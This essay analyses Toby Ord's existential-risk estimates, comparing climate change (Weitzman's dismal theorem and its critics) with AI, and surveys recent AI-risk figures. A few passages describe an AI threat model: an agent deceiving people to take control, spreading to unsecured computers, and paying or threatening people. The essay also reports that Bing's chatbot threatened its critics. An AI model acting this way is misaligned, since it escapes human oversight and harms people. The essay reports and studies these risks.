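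On this evidence, 30% looks far too high for the chance of collapse at 3°C. But the economic studies offer little help in choosing between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and the existential risk depends on which is closer to the truth. If there is a 50% chance of reaching 3°C, a 1 in 500 chance that this warming would cause an unrecoverable collapse is enough to give Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000.

### The dismal theorem

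Economists face the same difficulty when they compare the cost of cutting emissions with the harm this would prevent. They use a damage function, a rule that assigns a loss to each level of warming, and weight each loss by its probability. In Martin Weitzman's framing, more extreme warming is less probable but does more damage, so the expected loss depends on whether the probability falls faster than the damage rises.

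Suppose that the chance of warming above x is 1/x³, where x is measured in some convenient unit and is at least 1. The probability density is then 3/x⁴. If the damage is x², the expected loss is

∫ x² × (3/x⁴) dx = ∫ (3/x²) dx = 3

when the integral runs from 1 to infinity. If the damage is x⁴, the expected loss is

∫ x⁴ × (3/x⁴) dx = ∫ 3 dx = infinity

If we ignore all warming above x = 10, the first calculation gives 2.7 and the second gives 27. Raising the cutoff to 100 changes the results to 2.97 and 297. The cutoff hardly affects the answer with the milder damage function, but almost entirely determines it with the steeper one.

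In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that climate change could be like the second case. His "dismal theorem" concerns how much people should give up now to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future. An extra unit is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, so its expected value depends heavily on futures in which people have almost nothing.

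Weitzman assumed that people do not know how widely future outcomes are spread and must estimate this from a limited number of observations. Even if the outcomes follow a bell curve, uncertainty about its width produces a fat tail, because data on extreme events are the scarcest. In his model, the probability of a disaster falls as a power of its size, measured by the drop in the logarithm of consumption, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with size. For large enough disasters, the value rises faster than the probability falls, so the amount of consumption worth giving up today to secure an extra unit in the future is infinite.

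To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, which he linked to how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. On one set of assumptions, this minimum was 1% of present consumption, falling to 0.1% if people valued survival ten times as much. The answer depends on this minimum, and nobody has good evidence about it.

Weitzman also tried to show that the tail was large in practice. He estimated a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He began with 22 studies that, on average, gave a 5% chance of a climate sensitivity above 7°C. To allow for carbon escaping from warming soils and permafrost, he added 0.067 to the feedback factor, which raised 7°C to 11.5°C. Recent estimates of sensitivity make this much less alarming. Sherwood and colleagues' main calculation gave a 5%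 chance of a sensitivity above 4.7°C, which the same adjustment raises to 6.4°C.

### Objections to the theorem

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, argued that the theorem holds only if the value of extra consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, and either the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

Nordhaus looked for such a tail in economic history, using changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Ten-year declines of more than half made up about 1% of his observations. From how quickly declines became rarer as they grew larger, he calculated that risk aversion would have to be about 4 for the theorem to apply, while Weitzman had considered 2 plausible. This is useful evidence about national disasters, but the countries that suffered them could often rely on trade with or help from the rest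 of the world, which would not be available in a global disaster.

His other objection was to Weitzman's utility function, the rule that converts consumption into welfare. The function treats zero consumption as infinitely bad, which implies that people should pay even $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however tiny the chance of a collision. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of disaster when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

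Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, agreed that the utility function was at fault but rejected the other main objections. Some economists had pointed out that the infinity disappears if people can set aside a definite amount of consumption for the future. Millner replied that climate policy offers no such certainty, since a disaster remains possible under a wide range of policies. In his version of the model, expected welfare is finite only if

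g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

Here the probability density of warming falls as T to the power −g, damage grows as T to the power γ, and η measures risk aversion. The bell curve that Roe and Baker used for feedbacks gives g = 2. For the result to stay finite, η then has to be below 1.5 with γ = 2, as in Nordhaus's model, or below 1.15 with a steeper damage function that Weitzman proposed in 2010. So fairly ordinary assumptions can make the result infinite again, unless warming has an upper limit.

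Millner's solution was a utility function in which losing everything is extremely but not infinitely bad. With some functions of this kind, the tail has little effect on the best policy. Economists would still have to decide how bad a catastrophe is for society, which is partly an ethical question, and how to count the people who die or are never born. Weitzman and his critics had implicitly judged outcomes by average welfare, which need not fall when the population does.

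In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) replied that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the mathematical form he had given them. He thought standard models made extreme warming look almost harmless. In the damage function of Nordhaus's model, 10°C of warming costs only 19% of output. If that happened after two centuries of 2% annual growth, people would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus had never intended the function for such high temperatures.

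He also compared two distributions of climate sensitivity, both with a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 10°C was 1.4% with a fat tail and less than one in a million with a bell curve. He conceded that even the fat tail had little effect on the economics unless extreme warming did much more damage than the standard function implied.

Ord's argument does not need the dismal theorem. He is estimating the probability that warming causes an existential catastrophe. This equals the chance of each level of warming multiplied by the chance that it would cause such a catastrophe, summed over all levels. The total cannot exceed 1, however fat the tail. It could reach 1 in 1,000 even with a thin tail or a firm upper limit on climate sensitivity, for example if there were a 1% chance of exceeding 6°C and a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe in that case.

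Ord doesn't have to assume that losing humanity's future would be an infinite loss, because a finite loss could also justify spending a great deal to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of it. But he needs a figure for the chance that extreme warming would lead to catastrophe, and neither the heat-stress limits nor the economic models provide one.

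## Applying the same reasoning to estimates of AI risk

Ord could base part of his climate estimate on measurements, but his estimate for AI rests on judgement from beginning to end. He explained the 1 in 10 to Wiblin and colleagues as the product of two probabilities. He gave a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity in the next hundred years, and a 20% chance that humanity will then lose control of its future:

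0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The 50% was Ord's own view, but it also matched the typical estimate from AI experts and from surveys of the public. For the 20%, he noted that people trying to align AI with human values found it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. He also argued that humans, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, control the future of life on Earth because they can reason, communicate and work together in ways other animals can't, and that AI that was better at these things could take that control away.

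Losing control of an AI need not mean extinction. Ord thought that an AI might keep people alive but use them for its own goals, which would still be an existential catastrophe. It could gain power without robots by spreading to millions of unsecured computers and by paying, threatening or enticing people to act for it. So Ord could describe a route to catastrophe for AI, which he could not do for climate change. He was unsure how likely that route was.

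### How uncertainty affects the estimate

Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, noticed that Ord gave higher estimates for risks with less precedent. Ord agreed that the two were strongly connected. A long record without a catastrophe is evidence that a risk is low, and AI has no such record. He thinks the remaining uncertainty "generally counts against you".

Wiblin said people had been wrong to argue against acting on climate change on the grounds that nobody knew what it would do. The less people know, he argued, the harder it is to rule out an extremely bad outcome, so he thought it was equally wrong to dismiss AI on those grounds. Ord agreed, but added that ignorance also limits how high the estimate of risk can go, because someone who doesn't know what advanced AI will look like can't be 90% sure that it will end in catastrophe.

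This limit matters more for AI than for climate change. Allowing for a flaw in the reasoning can raise a tiny estimate a great deal but can hardly lower it. With AI, a flaw could matter in either direction. Suppose that an argument implies an 80% risk, that there is a 50% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is 5% if it is. Then the overall risk is

(0.5 × 80%) + (0.5 × 5%) = 42.5%

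and allowing for model uncertainty has nearly halved the estimate.

Ord described his own figure as an average. He imagined the probability that someone much better informed than anyone alive would give, spread his belief over a broad range of possible answers, and took the mean. To see how this works, take an invented example in which he gives a 60% chance to the answer being 1%, a 30% chance to 10%, and a 10% chance to 64%. The average is

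(0.6 × 1%) + (0.3 × 10%) + (0.1 × 64%) = 0.6% + 3% + 6.4% = 10%

Someone with these beliefs thinks the risk is probably about 1%, but should use 10% when making decisions. Almost two thirds of the 10% comes from the least likely case. If research ruled that case out, the estimate would fall to 3.6% ÷ 0.9, or 4%.

Ord concluded that large, uncertain estimates could move the most with the least new evidence. They could rise as well as fall. If research could settle whether the worst case is true, an estimate of 10% would have a 90% chance of falling to 4% and a 10% chance of rising to 64%, so its expected value would still be 10%.

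The mathematician Timothy Gowers acted on this kind of uncertainty, as he describes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He had long worried more about climate change than about AI, but he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because the stakes were so high and he didn't know how worried he ought to be. By his calculation, lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This is a good reason to study the risk, but it isn't an estimate of how large the risk is.

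### Where the comparison with climate change breaks down

Weitzman's paper on the dismal theorem mentions AI only in passing. He listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen or so dangers whose worst cases might compare with catastrophic climate change. He did not feel that any of them was nearly as critical as climate change, but admitted that this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition".

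Weitzman gave grounds for reassurance about only two of the other risks. Natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes, so genetically modified crops are unlikely to overrun wild plants, and astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Neither kind of evidence exists for AI. Weitzman's test is how much prior knowledge and past experience limit the worst outcomes, and by that test AI looks more like climate change than like asteroids.

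Weitzman's mathematics applies less well to AI risk. He counted any distribution with a finite range as thin-tailed, and a probability can only lie between 0 and 1. Beliefs about the probability of an AI catastrophe can therefore be wide and lopsided, as in the example above, but they can't have a fat tail, although the size of the loss could. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI is also too high to be a remote tail. Someone who ignored every risk below 1 in 100 would drop climate change from his list but keep AI.

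Climate scientists also have a single parameter to measure, an equation that links feedbacks to warming, and evidence from past climates, which eventually let them narrow the range of climate sensitivity. Neither of Ord's two factors for AI is a physical quantity, and nobody has ever built something more intelligent than humanity. The closest counterpart to these factors in the climate argument is the chance that a given level of warming would cause an unrecoverable collapse, which nobody can measure either.

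The evidence about AI is less independent, too. Ice-age temperatures and satellite measurements of clouds can't influence each other, but people who estimate AI risk read one another's estimates. Language models may be repeating those estimates as well. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. About a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models were probably echoing their training data. The models' agreement therefore adds very little to the evidence.

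Unlike climate sensitivity, the risk from AI can change while people are trying to estimate it, because developers' actions affect it. In his 2024 talk, Ord said that competition between the largest technology companies had increased the risk and that growing interest from governments had reduced it. A new estimate for AI may therefore reflect a change in the risk itself.

Koehler found it strange to give a 20% chance to an outcome that nobody wants and that people would cause themselves. Ord accepted that people would probably not switch on an AI that was certain to ruin them. But countries had strategic reasons to build nuclear arsenals that could destroy everyone, and he expected the evidence about AI to stay ambiguous. Some developers would then put the risk at 50% and others at 2%, and those with the lowest estimates would go ahead.

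Suppose five developers judge the risk independently, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to proceed. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Disagreement about AI risk can therefore add to the risk. The climate's sensitivity doesn't depend on whether people agree about it, although disagreement can delay cuts in emissions.

### Does the argument prove too much?

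Koehler and Wiblin both pointed out that if uncertainty is a reason to worry, people should worry most about the dangers nobody has thought of. Wiblin said the argument implied that everyone should work on whatever they knew least about. Ord agreed that uncertainty isn't enough without specific reasons for concern. His reasons for concern about AI were the analogy with human intelligence and the argument that an agent would have reason to deceive people and take control from them, whatever it was built to maximise. Without these, he would be much less concerned.

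This answer defends Ord's AI estimate better than his climate estimate, because his only specific reasons for fearing unknown effects of warming were its speed and lack of precedent. He also gave other human-made dangers, including unforeseen ones, a 1 in 30 chance, and admitted that he found it harder to explain why this figure wasn't higher than to explain why it wasn't lower.

Thorstad, who also thinks Ord's climate figure is too high, objects that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In *#18 David Thorstad*, Pierson and Gibert asked him what makes a claim extraordinary. He said he meant implausible, and that the disagreement was "mostly back to priors". They replied that a correct prediction of the Moon landings would have sounded implausible in 1750. Thorstad answered that what matters is how well people can tell the few true predictions of this kind from the many false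 ones. He thinks they do it badly, and gave the example of earlier warnings that self-replicating nanobots would kill everyone.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the prior. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 such predictions is true, and that careful critics end up believing 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. The probability that a prediction they believe is true is

(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 1.8%

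Ord would not be troubled by this result. He told Wiblin and colleagues that 2% was "not all that different" from his 10%, because a little evidence could change such an uncertain estimate by a factor of five, and because people should do much the same at either level of risk. But if only 1 in 100,000 such predictions is true, the estimate falls to about 0.02%, and it is much less clear that people should still do the same.

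Ord rejects starting from an especially sceptical prior. He thinks demanding proof may help science avoid false positives, but that people should form their own beliefs by starting from whatever seems realistic. If something more intelligent than humans existed, he would start by putting the chance of humans losing control somewhere between 5% and 95%, and he sees no reason to start near zero. He concedes that there may be too little evidence to bring people with different priors into agreement.

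Thorstad's principle has more force against some claims about AI than others. Jacob Haimes interviewed him in October 2025 about the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is vastly more intelligent than any human. That is a much stronger claim than Ord needs, since his first factor requires only that AI surpass humanity within a hundred years, at any speed.

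### Estimates in 2025 and 2026

The most recent large survey of AI researchers with published results dates from 2023, and its organisers published the full paper in 2025. Kauk reports that 1,321 researchers answered the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment that he later put to the language models. Their median answer was 5%, their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0 to 70%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the same team ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025.

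The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Someone who thought each researcher equally likely to be right would average the answers, as Ord averages over his own uncertainty, and get 16.2%, but someone who suspected that the extreme answers were careless would prefer the median. Neither figure is directly comparable with Ord's, which covers a hundred years, because the question set no deadline.

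*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't show how large they think the risk is, since a person could hold that view whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%.

Some AI safety researchers have given higher personal estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10% (Harford 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Geoffrey Irving gave about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

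Hubinger's figure is similar to Ord's but much more pessimistic, because it covers ten years instead of a hundred and counts only extinction, whereas Ord also includes futures in which people survive but lose control. These researchers know the technology well, but people who already feared AI were probably more likely to choose this work, so their estimates may be higher than those of equally well-informed people in other fields.

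Forecasters on a standing panel gave lower estimates for a different outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow, and at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. These forecasts are only a rough guide to existential risk, because humanity might recover from a catastrophe of this size, and it could lose control of its future with far fewer deaths.

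Harford points out that forecasters normally check a prediction by setting a deadline and waiting, which doesn't work if the prediction is that everyone will die. He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such events became common, researchers could study how quickly they become rarer as their size increases, as Nordhaus did with economic declines. But they would still have to assume that accidents killing 50 people have something in common with a loss of control over the future, and the two may have different causes.

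Ord gave no new figure in 2024. He called the overall picture for AI "mixed" and said that none of his estimates had changed much.

### Which of the two factors new evidence changes

Evidence that AI is becoming more capable is mainly relevant to Ord's first factor, the chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity. In 2024 he thought that language models might plateau near human ability because they learn from human writing. That now looks doubtful, because AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. But Ord's starting value for the first factor was 50%, so it can at most double. If smarter-than-human AI were certain and the second factor stayed the same, his estimate would rise from 10% to 20%.

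The second factor, the chance of then losing control, could change the estimate much more. With the first factor at 50%, the total could be from 0 to 50%. A total of 2% would require 96% confidence that humanity would keep control. Wiblin thought even 95% was a strong claim about a technology that didn't exist yet.

Experts on the forecasting panel argued that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt, so evidence of rapid progress could raise the second factor as well as the first.

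Evidence about alignment bears directly on the second factor, and so far it is mixed. In 2020 Ord said he would be much less worried if advanced AI only answered questions and nobody could or would turn it into an agent, a system that pursues goals by acting in the world. Language models at first seemed to meet this condition, but by 2024 he expected people to be able to build powerful agents from them, and developers have since done so.

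Ord also noted that language models, unlike earlier game-playing systems, had been trained on so much human writing that they had already learned a great deal about human values. He thought the remaining problem was making those values guide their behaviour. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had shown in 2023 that learning about values wasn't enough, when it threatened people who criticised it. It behaved as if it wanted revenge, though Ord didn't think it really did.

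In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The same month, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk but put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Hubinger's two judgements are consistent, because the second factor concerns systems more intelligent than humanity. Good behaviour by today's models lowers that factor only to the extent that more capable models will behave the same way.
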